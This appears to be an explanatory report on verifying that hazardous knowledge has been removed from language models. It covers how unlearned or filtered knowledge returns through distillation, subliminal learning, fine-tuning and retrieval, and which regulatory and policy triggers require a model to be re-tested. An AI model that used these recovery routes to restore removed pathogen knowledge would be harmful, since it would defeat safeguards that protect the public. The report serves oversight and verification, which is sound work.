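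The experiment closest to a removal claim used WMDP and Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion weights. UNDO made both RMU and MaxEnt more resistant to relearning on the biology and cybersecurity questions. But it lowered the MMLU score from about 55% to 49%, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues were limited to 300 million tokens of distillation, 0.015% of what Gemma was originally trained on, so they had to use light damage (α = 0.25). When they raised α to 0.6, the model never recovered, and its MMLU score stayed at 25%, no better than guessing. The near-equality with perfect filtering has therefore been shown so far only in small models that learned Korean or arithmetic, not for hazardous knowledge in a large model.

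### Why the teacher decides the result

Distillation copies what a teacher expresses in its probabilities. Knowledge that the teacher holds in its weights but never expresses gives the student nothing to learn from. The outcome depends on the student's starting weights as well:

| | The teacher still expresses the knowledge | The teacher no longer expresses it |
|---|---|---|
| Student starts from fresh weights | It can learn the knowledge | It lacks the knowledge and relearns slowly |
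| Student starts from weights that hold the knowledge | It keeps the knowledge | It stops showing the knowledge but relearns quickly |

Filtering the text may not stop a student from learning what was removed, because the teacher's probabilities can still reveal it. In the LessWrong discussion, one of the paper's authors gives the example of a company with data centres in Y and Z, where Y is secret. The developer deletes every sentence about Y but leaves a harmless one saying that the company has a data centre in Z. At the place name, the teacher gives a high probability to both Y and Z, and a student that learns those probabilities learns the secret.

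The team had seen this effect in a preliminary experiment. They distilled a teacher that had not undergone unlearning, but removed text about the forget subject from the distillation data. With simple children's stories, the student still did well on the forget subject. Filtering worked much better with English and Korean, presumably because a Korean word is seldom a likely next word in an English sentence. Pathogen biology is more like the children's stories. It shares sentences, terms and methods with the rest of biology, so a teacher that has not undergone unlearning could pass it on through many texts about harmless subjects.

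An unlearned teacher could leak in the same way. The critic of UNDO suspected that a model treated with RMU produces noise when it recognises a harmful text and behaves normally otherwise. If so, the model would pass its original knowledge to the student through any harmful passage it failed to recognise. The UNDO paper had not tested this. Shone and Dunlap's results make it a reasonable worry, because most of the unlearned models they examined still favoured the right answers in their probabilities. If A is to be a teacher, a verifier should check its probabilities for written-out answers as well as its choice of letter.

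### Subliminal learning

Some traits pass from a teacher model to a student through text that seems unrelated to them. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* the following year as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a number and fine-tuned a student on the lists. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. The preference transferred when both models came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

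Cloud's team explained this by shared initial weights. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose teacher and student both start from *θ*₀ and the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount *δ*. On any text, the two models' outputs then differ by about *Jδ*, where the matrix *J* records how each output responds to each weight. If the student reduces the squared difference by gradient descent, its first step is η*J*ᵀ*Jδ*, and

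> *δ* · (η *J*ᵀ*J δ*) = η ‖*Jδ*‖² ≥ 0

So whatever the text is about, the student's first training step cannot move it away from the teacher, and moves it closer if their outputs differ at all. There is no reason to expect a student with different starting weights to move along *δ*.

Later studies disagree about how general subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a way of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. In their experiments, it was strongest with matrices of intermediate size, vanished under full fine-tuning, and usually faded if the system prompt differed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues, however, found it under full fine-tuning in a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found it between models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures.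 Shared initial weights are therefore not strictly necessary, though they make subliminal learning much stronger.

The table gives their results for students trained on number lists. A run counts as a success if the student's final preference was stronger than that of every student in the control group. The last column shows the median increase among successful runs.

| What teacher and student shared | Successful runs | Increase in the probability of naming the animal |
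|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

On-policy distillation passed on preferences more consistently, and the transfer was not clearly stronger when the student and teacher came from the same model. Rewording the teacher's text may not prevent the transfer either. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that preferences can pass through faithful paraphrases of unrelated sentences, though only two of the five preferences tested did so strongly.

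All of these results concern dispositions. One proposed explanation for how a student acquires a single preference, such as a favourite animal, is that it learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations. Knowledge of pathogens consists of thousands of separate facts, which would hardly fit into one direction. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to knowledge. They trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill that no model could have learned in pretraining. They then trained a student built from the same base model on the teacher's word lists and answers to everyday questions.

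The student explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. It had to learn the teacher's probabilities to do this, and a student trained only on the generated text explained none of the variance. Generated text alone did strengthen an ability the student already had, raising its accuracy at counting letters from 27% to 60%. A student from another model family, trained on the output of a similar teacher, did not improve.

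Subliminal learning of facts about the world remains untested. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) reports the nearest result. Its student models could describe a hidden behaviour of their teacher even after all examples of it had been removed, but that is knowledge about a model rather than about the world. The letter-counting result is more worrying for B. If B starts from a checkpoint with suppressed pathogen knowledge, an older teacher from the same base might strengthen that knowledge through harmless text. If B instead starts from random weights and filtered data, it has no such knowledge to strengthen, and is far more likely to learn about pathogens from ordinary mentions of them in the teacher's text.

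### Tests on hazardous knowledge

No published experiment appears to have distilled an unfiltered teacher into a filtered student and then measured the student's hazardous knowledge. The children's stories experiment is closest in design, but its result is preliminary and its subject is harmless. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) is closest in subject. It found that fine-tuning an open model on a stronger model's harmless text closed about 40% of the gap between the two in hazardous chemistry. The open model's developer had not removed that subject, so the text may have brought out knowledge the model already had, and a filtered student might gain less.

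The missing experiment is to train two students on the same filtered data, one with an unfiltered teacher and one with a filtered teacher, then compare their scores and how much effort it takes to recover the removed knowledge from each. O'Brien and colleagues have already released filtered and unfiltered models that could serve as the teachers.

### How much relevant text B might contain

Suppose B's developer has the older model write a trillion tokens of training text, and 0.01% of it is about the subject that A's developer removed. B then trains on

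> 10¹² × 0.0001 = 10⁸

or 100 million relevant tokens. That is about a third of the 305 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their largest attempt to restore filtered knowledge. A share that looks negligible can therefore amount to a lot of text. If a filter catches 99% of it, a million tokens remain.

B's 100 million tokens would not necessarily take it a third of the way to recovering the knowledge, because 305 million is not a known threshold for recovery. Those 305 million tokens also came from scientific text on the subject, in one concentrated run at the end of training. B's tokens would be scattered among at least a trillion others. Some would be harmless remarks about infection, many would repeat the same facts, and some would be wrong. Still, Rathi and Radford's filter was weak when started late, which suggests that knowledge from scattered early text can survive a lot of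 later training without more such text.

A given number of fine-tuning tokens also restores more knowledge in some models than in others. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their one-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a filtering-only model to match an unfiltered model's performance. In distillation, students can inherit more from fewer examples when they train on the teacher's probabilities. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the teachers did so about 95% of the time. Students trained on 90,000 of the teachers' number lists, with the teachers' probabilities, answered 23.5% of such prompts in French. Without the probabilities, a student trained on 4.5 million lists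 reached 17% at best.

So a verifier can use the calculation to see that B's synthetic text needs checking, but must test B to find out what it learned. Even estimating the share of relevant documents requires a large sample. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, a random sample of 10,000 will contain about one and quite possibly none. A sample of a million would contain about 100, enough to estimate the share to within roughly 20%.

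### Records of training ancestry

A verifier can't reconstruct this history from B's answers and needs the developer's records. The table lists what they would have to contain.

| Record | What the verifier can judge from it |
|---|---|
| The checkpoint B started from, and whether it predates the removal | Whether the knowledge was in B's weights from the start |
| The exact version of each teacher, with any removal verdict on it | Whether a teacher could still express the knowledge |
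| Each teacher's own training data and teachers | Whether the knowledge, or a hidden trait, could have come from further back |
| Whether B learned from probabilities, generated text or both | Whether filtering the text could have been enough |
| The prompts, size and relevant share of each synthetic data set | How much relevant text B saw |
| The filter used on each data set, with its measured miss rate | How much relevant text got through |
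| The sources and dates of web crawls | Whether B could have trained on posted outputs of earlier models |

Testing a teacher model cannot replace knowing its training history. Tang and colleagues used documents to give teachers a preference, varying only where in each document the preference appeared. The teachers ended up about equally biased, but their students differed in how biased they were.

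The records also have to cover data sets that the developer downloaded. In the general distillation corpus that Lee and colleagues assembled for the WMDP experiment, 29% of the text came from public collections written by Llama, Qwen, Phi and Gemma models. That text did little harm there, because the student learned to match its own teacher's probabilities instead of learning from the text itself. A developer who trained B directly on the text in those collections would add several teachers to B's ancestry, none of which had undergone capability removal.

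Public documentation may not disclose whether a model was trained on another model's outputs. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI filtered the pretraining data of these two open models for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o. Its descriptions of the pretraining and post-training data don't mention whether any of the text or training targets came from other models. A verifier with only this card could not rule out that the models learned from a teacher model that had the knowledge the filter was meant to exclude.

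If a record is missing, the cautious assumption is that the unknown teacher had the knowledge. B's developer could then not rely on the verdict on A or on its own filter, and would have to support the claim with tests of B alone. Records can also be wrong, and outsiders can use tests of descent to partly check which models B came from.

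## Which changes require a new check

Records of B's ancestry help only if somebody looks at them at the right time. A re-verification trigger is a condition under which an earlier removal verdict needs checking again. If the trigger is too narrow, models that have regained the removed knowledge stay in use, and if it is too broad, testers waste time on edits that could not have affected the verdict.

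### Six kinds of trigger

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Silent updates and gradual change | Anything that happens between two dates |
| Training computation | Large further training runs | Short runs that restore knowledge, and every change to the configuration |
| Measured capability | A rise in the hazardous score, whatever caused it | Knowledge that the chosen test does not bring out |
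| Changed components | New retrieval, tools or routing, before anyone has measured their effect | Changes to the weights |
| Incidents | Dangerous uses that no tester thought of | Harm that has not happened yet, or that nobody traced to the model |
| Better test methods | Verdicts that were wrong from the start | Changes to the model itself |

Checking on a fixed timetable works even if the developer discloses nothing, but it is slow to detect changes. If checks come every six months and an update restores the removed knowledge at a random moment between them, the knowledge remains available for three months on average before the next check.

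Measured capability is closest to what a removal verdict is about, provided the measure is narrow enough. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, propose two ways to measure how far a modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. One gives each model a score in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

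> d(*C*_o, *C*_a) = Σ_i |*C*_o,i − *C*_a,i|

Here *C*_o holds the scores of the original model and *C*_a those of the altered one. The other compares the two models' answers question by question:

> κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is how far their answer probabilities agree and *c*_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

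Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the broad scores because a general-purpose model can do many different things. The question-by-question measure is better for a removal claim, because pathogen knowledge could return in full and barely change the four broad scores, while agreement on a set of biology questions would drop. However, Pacchiardi and colleagues also recommend reading the probabilities from the option letters, which would miss answers that an unlearned model still favours when they are written out.

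Whatever the measure, each update should be compared with the artifact that the verifier tested. Suppose that artifact scored 36% on hazardous biology, the threshold is 45%, and a rise of three points requires a new check. If each update is compared only with the release before it, five updates that add two points each will raise the score to 46% without requiring a check. Comparison with the tested artifact would require one at the second update, when the score reaches 40%.

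Better test methods also require a new check, which is easy to overlook because the model has not changed. For example, a removal claim based only on multiple-choice answers needed a new check once researchers showed that written-out answers could reveal capabilities that multiple-choice tests miss.

### Capability gains without new weights

A rule that requires a new check only after training misses every improvement that needs no training. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call these improvements non-model gains in *Position* and describe three main kinds.

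Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. One such technique made a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Systems gain comes from tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds (software that organises a model's work into many steps). For example, Google DeepMind's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Asset gain comes from resources that the developer and its testers did not have, such as classified documents or data on non-public pathogens. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as using 1,000 times more pretraining computation would have.

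How much these gains threaten a removal claim depends on how the developer removed the knowledge. Retrieval and restricted data can supply the missing facts directly, as the paper abstracts did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. With extra inference computation alone, a model can't look up a fact that its weights lack, although a strong model might work some facts out. Extra computation is a bigger worry after unlearning, because the facts may still be in the weights. In the postcode experiment described earlier, changing how the model chose words recovered most of the answers. A change to sampling settings could therefore justify a new check on an unlearned model and be harmless for a filtered one.

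Goemans and colleagues accept that tests of the base model still matter, but want other controls added to them. They anticipate the objection that the base model will remain the main limit on what a system can do. This objection is weak for removed knowledge, because the abstracts made up for the missing facts without any change to the base model.

They also observe that developers increasingly ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, because the model's maximum capability is so hard to determine. Those limits correspond to the budget *b* in a removal verdict. If the verifier states *b* in money, cheaper chips or better scaffolds let an actor get more out of the model for the same budget, so the verdict becomes less reliable even though neither the weights nor the configuration has changed.

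Continual learning, in which a deployed model keeps updating its own weights, would make it harder to decide when a new check is needed. Today's language models are largely static, so a verifier can list their versions. If the weights changed every day, a rule requiring a new check after each update would be triggered constantly, and only scheduled checks or continuous measurement would be practical.

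### The EU Code of Practice

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out detailed triggers that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. The Code's safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

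Measure 1.2 requires the developer to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points described and justified in its safety framework. The developer can define these points by time, training computation, stage of development, user access, inference computation or affordances, such as the tools a model can use. The evaluations may be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. Depending on the results, and on monitoring and incident reports, the developer widens the assessment or repeats it in full.

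A full assessment is always due before a model first reaches the market. The developer explains in a Model Report why the risks are acceptable, and under Measure 7.6 it must update that report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. A condition has come true that the developer had named in the report as one that would invalidate its reasoning.
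2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more inference computation.
3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New findings undermine the earlier evaluations, or evaluation methods have materially improved.

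The first ground is the most useful for removal claims because the developer can tailor it to the removal method. For a filtered model, the report could list any training on text that has not gone through the original filter, and for a model treated with NPO, it could list any further training.

If the ground is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish both the full assessment and the updated report before the change reaches the market. In other cases it has a "reasonable" time. So if one of the grounds applies, the developer of A can't ship A.1 first and test it later. But the developer decides whether one applies, and may have no reason to suspect a problem. Training on film reviews, which few people would expect to teach biosecurity, raised the hazardous score of Fan and colleagues' NPO model. A lighter evaluation after each training run would have caught the rise, but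 the Code lets developers choose other trigger points.

For its most capable models, a developer must also send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model passes the Code's "similarly safe or safer" test. To rely on the first exception, the developer needs to have checked for changes. Because the requirement covers only the most capable models, A may no longer need six-monthly updates once B is on the market, even though customers are still building on A.

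Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office still expects to rely mainly on technical discussions with companies and to use its formal powers when those discussions fail.

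### When a changed model counts as the same model

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. Anything the developer later does to the model, before or after release, is part of that lifecycle and doesn't create a new model. The Commission chose this broad definition because distillation, quantisation and weight merging make it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins.

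EU law therefore treats A.1 as the same model as A. This doesn't excuse the developer from testing A.1, since the duty to assess risks lasts for the model's whole life. But the statement "we have assessed this model" can be legally correct when only one version of the model has been tested. A successor, B, is a new model if it has its own pretraining run. But if the developer builds B on a checkpoint from before the removal, B is still legally A, even though its weights contain the knowledge that was removed from A.

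Removal probably can't take a model out of the systemic-risk category either. The Commission doesn't accept existing or planned mitigations as a reason to exempt a model, and the Code counts cleaning the training data as a mitigation. A developer can instead argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind that decision change substantially.

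A company that modifies another developer's model takes on a provider's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative criterion, the Commission compares the computation used for the modification with that used to train the original:

> *C*_mod > *C*_orig / 3

If the company can't find out or estimate *C*_orig, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the threshold must document its modification and the new training data. If the original model had systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and take on the duties to assess and reduce that risk, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

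For removed knowledge, this threshold is far too high. Full fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as pretraining, so the criterion comes down to a third of the original number of tokens. For O'Brien and colleagues' models, that is about 183 billion tokens, 600 times as many as in their largest attack. For Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model, it is 105 billion, at least 80 times as many as recovery took. In money, a third of 10²⁵ operations would cost

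> 3.3 × 10²⁴ / (1.21 × 10¹⁸ per hour) × $4 per hour ≈ $11 million

at the chip speed and price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed. They put the cost of restoring viral knowledge to that protein model at less than $80. The protein model would fall outside these rules in any case. Training it took about 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, below the 10²³ that indicates a general-purpose model, and it does not produce language.

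According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission deliberately set the threshold high to keep most fine-tuning free of these duties, so that companies can build on existing models. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

The number is only indicative, though, and the guidelines are not binding. The underlying test is whether capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, so a regulator could argue that a modification that restores pathogen knowledge meets it, even if it uses little compute. Who controls the weights also matters. If the medical company builds A-Med through the developer's own fine-tuning service, the Commission might treat the developer as the modifier.

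### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. Lawmakers added the same requirement to New York's RAISE Act in the amendments of March 2026, which Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes as mirroring California's law. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

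New York and California both seem to let large developers decide what "substantially" means. A large developer's published framework must explain how it determines when its models have changed enough to require disclosure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and Cooley reports that New York copied its framework requirements from California. Developers can therefore choose different tests. A developer whose test relies on general benchmarks could restore a removed capability without counting the model as substantially modified. Because the test is public, verifiers can criticise it before anything goes wrong.

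The trigger requires a report on matters such as the release date, supported languages and types of output, not a new test of a removal claim. California also sets some duties with fixed schedules or deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) mentions a yearly review of the framework. It also mentions summaries of the catastrophic risks from a large developer's internal use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

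Successor models made by distillation may fall outside New York's law. The version signed in December 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A small distilled model could inherit hazardous knowledge from the full model and still be well below that threshold.

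### Company policies

Where the law leaves the judgement to developers, their own policies matter more. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, sets rules for the scope, timing and external review of Risk Reports. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies to covered models that OpenAI has deployed externally and to some internal uses. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the framework calls for updates when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. These conditions closely follow Measure 7.6.

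OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a capability trigger, under which the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. If removing a capability kept a model below that threshold, an update that restored the capability would trigger the requirement, provided somebody measured the change.

Google has signed the Code, so Measure 7.6 applies to Google DeepMind's systemic-risk models in the EU whatever the company's own framework contains. Meta has not signed, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the AI Act's requirements.

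Companies can rewrite these policies at any time. Anthropic's has gone from version 1.0 to 3.4 in under three years, and OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). If a verifier relies on the developer's policy to determine when a re-test is due, that rule may change after the verdict, so it is safer to write the triggers into the verdict itself.

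### Capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall object that rules about "material" or "substantial" change rarely include behavioural thresholds. In August 2026 they proposed three triggers, each with its own consequence.

A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores past a set threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses, or introduces a dangerous capability. The provider must then fully re-evaluate the model. A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move too far from their earlier pattern. The provider must then update the documentation. A component trigger applies when the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, inference budget or tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens). The provider must then log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

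The proposal would make silent updates harder, and it covers the system layer, which the one-third rule does not. But its requirements don't quite suit removal claims. Connecting a filtered model to a library of scientific papers would count as a component change, which the provider would only have to disclose. A removal verdict should be retested when the model gains a new retrieval source.

Drift also doesn't reliably show whether removed knowledge has come back. A new tone could set off the drift trigger, while a few restored facts about pathogens would hardly show up in thousands of ordinary answers. The capability trigger covers the return of a dangerous capability, but someone has to run the right test to notice it.

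Abraham and Bucknall present their numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave open how to calibrate them. They warn that providers may tune their models to the reference tests while behaviour changes elsewhere. Rotating the tests and letting qualified outsiders use unpublished ones would reduce this problem but not eliminate it. The Silent Updates Scorecard, their survey of nine providers, found that six have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

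### A.1, A-Med and B under the rules

The table covers the case where A's developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ operations and has signed the Code, and where the medical company trains A-Med on its own computers.

| Rule | A.1 | A-Med | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Same model as A, so the developer's duties continue | The company becomes a provider only if it changes A significantly, with a third of A's training computation as the guide | New model if trained from scratch, same model as A if built on an old checkpoint |
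| EU Code | Full assessment before release if the update materially undermines the earlier one, otherwise lighter evaluations at the developer's trigger points | No duty for the company below the provider threshold, but A's developer may have to respond if A's use changes materially | Full assessment before release |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Transparency report if the developer regards A.1 as substantially modified | Probably nothing | Transparency report if B is itself a frontier model |
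| Abraham and Bucknall's proposal | New evaluation if a capability threshold is crossed, updated documentation if behaviour drifts | Hard to apply if the company downloaded the weights, because the proposal is mainly for hosted services | Triggers apply if B replaces A under the same name |

B gets the most attention, and its developer would probably test a new flagship anyway. A-Med gets the least, although the experiments on related text and on filtered medical knowledge suggest it is the most likely of the three to regain what A lacked. If a model was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning it on 3 billion more would add only 0.02% to its training data, far below any threshold based on computation.

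A's developer could close part of this gap by writing a licence that requires a new check after any fine-tuning on biomedical text, however small the run. The company would then have to test A-Med before using it. That would cover the clearest danger, but training on unrelated subjects can also restore the removed knowledge. If A's weights are openly downloadable, the developer might never learn that A-Med exists.

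### The cost of checking harmless updates

One objection to requiring frequent checks is that most updates are harmless. If every bug fix had to wait for a full evaluation, users would live with the bugs for longer, and developers might also delay safety improvements.

Under the Code, developers need not repeat the parts of an earlier assessment that still fit the model's risks. They can also submit a report up to 15 business days late if they provide an interim report and the AI Office agrees they are acting in good faith. But a developer shouldn't assume that an old removal result still applies just because the new training data is about something other than the removed capability.

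A new storage format, new chips or a faster algorithm needs no new test if the model's outputs stay identical. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that such a change can't alter the model's behaviour, and the developer can check this by comparing outputs from before and after the change. Quantisation does need a test, because it changes the weights.

For everything else, the cheapest test is very cheap. Suppose a model has 300 billion weights and each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions takes 200 tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per weight per token, so the whole set needs

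> 2 × 300 billion × 1,273 × 200 ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

At the speed Maiwald and colleagues assumed, that takes under eight minutes on one chip and costs about 50 cents. Even repeating O'Brien and colleagues' attack with 305 million tokens on a model of this size would cost about $1,800 in computation. The need for expert testers and days of waiting are bigger burdens than the computation, which is a good argument for running the automated test on every release and the full test only in cases that need it.

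The quick test can't entirely replace the full one. Fan and colleagues' Qwen model treated with RMU would have passed the quick test after training on each of the unrelated tasks, although training on the removed material sharply raised its score. A low score after an update shows that the model isn't displaying the knowledge now, but not how easily someone could bring it back, so the full test must still be scheduled separately.

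Developers might prefer to have a whole class of updates approved in advance. The AI Act similarly doesn't count changes to high-risk systems that keep learning after release as substantial modifications if the provider planned and assessed those changes at the outset. To approve updates this way for capability-removal claims, a verifier would need an upper limit on how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can set such a limit and doubt that one will appear soon.

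A track record could partly replace new checks, but it takes time to build. If ten similar updates in a row have left the removal intact, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26% per update at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% takes about 60 clean updates. These figures assume the updates are independent and alike, so a new kind of training data or a new base model would restart the count.

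## How to re-test a changed model

Some of the evidence behind the verdict on A still holds for A.1, A-Med or even B, so a verifier starts a re-test by working out which parts do. A verifier who instead repeated every test after every change would soon fall behind the developer's releases and would learn nothing new from much of the work.

### Which evidence still counts

Reynolds treats the argument behind a verdict as a chain of links, each with its own claim, assumptions and evidence. An update reopens the links whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Task definitions, rules for choosing questions and scoring procedures can often stay as they are, but claims about a model's outputs need new evidence when the model has changed materially. For a removal claim, the chain might look like this:

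| Link | A.1 (further post-training) | A with a new retrieval source | B (new pretraining) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer removed the knowledge as described | Open for the new training data | Stands | Open |
| The model scores below the threshold | Open | Open | Open |
| It stays below after fine-tuning up to budget *b* | Open | Open | Open |
| The test questions track more sensitive knowledge | Stands, unless the new data contained the questions | Open, because the source may cover public questions better than sensitive ones | Stands, unless the data contained the questions |
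| Without this knowledge, the model gives little help with weapons | Stands, unless the update added related skills | Open | Open if B is more capable |

A-Med reopens at least the same links as A.1. In every column, the verifier can reuse the questions, scoring rules and fine-tuning recipes, which saves most of the design work.

The verifier also needs A's answer to each question, because an average can hide large changes. If δ_i is the change in the score on question *i*, the mean of δ_i gives the net change and the mean of |δ_i| shows how much individual scores moved. Reynolds cites a data set in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the median net change was 0.7 percentage points, but the median movement on individual questions was 6.8. If A.1 gained 60 correct answers about one virus and lost 60 about others, its total would equal A's,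 and a verifier who had kept only the totals would miss the change.

Comparing A.1 with A can't replace the original threshold, though. If A could already give dangerous information about one pathogen and A.1 can too, the comparison will show no change.

When a provider won't freeze a version for testing or explain what it changed, Reynolds would allow only a narrower or conditional claim, and rejects applying the old evidence to the changed model by default.

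### Dynamic safety cases

A dynamic safety case links each claim to something the developer measures continuously, so the argument stays current between tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* calls these measurements Safety Performance Indicators and gives them alert thresholds. It also asks for evidence that each new version is as safe as the one before, with timestamps and automatic links to earlier versions' results.

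For A, the indicators could include the hazardous score of every release, the number of tokens of further training since the verifier's test, and the list of connected retrieval sources. An alert on one indicator would suspend the claim that depends on it and leave the rest of the case in force.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that aviation, rail and nuclear operators already maintain their safety cases throughout a system's life. It recommends that an AI safety case define what triggers a reassessment, including new intelligence about threats as well as model updates. It warns that even a well-built case "degrades silently" without such triggers.

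Indicators respond only to what they measure, so a routine score, like the quick test described earlier, can't show how easily the knowledge would return. Monitoring also comes after release, and Reynolds objects to letting a high-stakes system cause harm to find out whether it is safe.

### What a score on 1,273 questions can show

The 1,273 biology questions in WMDP stand in for all the questions somebody could ask about the subject, so a score on them has a sampling error. For a model that gets 32% right, the standard error is

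> √(0.32 × 0.68 / 1,273) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

If two equally knowledgeable models each answered a separate set of this size, their scores would differ by up to

> 1.96 × √2 × 1.3 ≈ 3.6 points

in 95% of cases, through sampling alone. A rise of two points from A to A.1 would then be well within the noise.

The same error affects the threshold. Reynolds suggests fixing three possible outcomes before the test. The result supports the claim if the upper confidence limit is below the threshold, defeats it if the lower limit is above the threshold, and otherwise leaves it unresolved. With a threshold of 45% and one-sided 95% limits, A.1 passes at about 42.7% or less and fails at about 47.3% or more. REX's result of 42.8% on Qwen after the update would have narrowly missed a pass under this rule. If the result is unresolved, the verifier should test the model on more questions and shouldn't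 count the result as a pass.

A higher score also doesn't always mean more knowledge. Since the longest option is so often correct, A.1 could gain ten points over A just by learning to pick it. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" are usually correct too. It also tested the options in all 24 orders. One small model, gemma-2b-it, answered 172 questions correctly in every order, but it got 39 of those right in every order even without the question text. A verifier can run both checks on the questions that A.1 gained, and discount any that it gets wrong in some order or gets right without the question text. If that removes most of the gains, the update probably improved the model's test-taking and not its knowledge of biology.

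### Small increases that add up

A verifier may tolerate small rises in score to allow for sampling error, but these add up if each update is compared only with the previous release. With a tolerance of 3.6 points, ten updates that each raise the score by two points would all pass and take the model from 32% to 52%.

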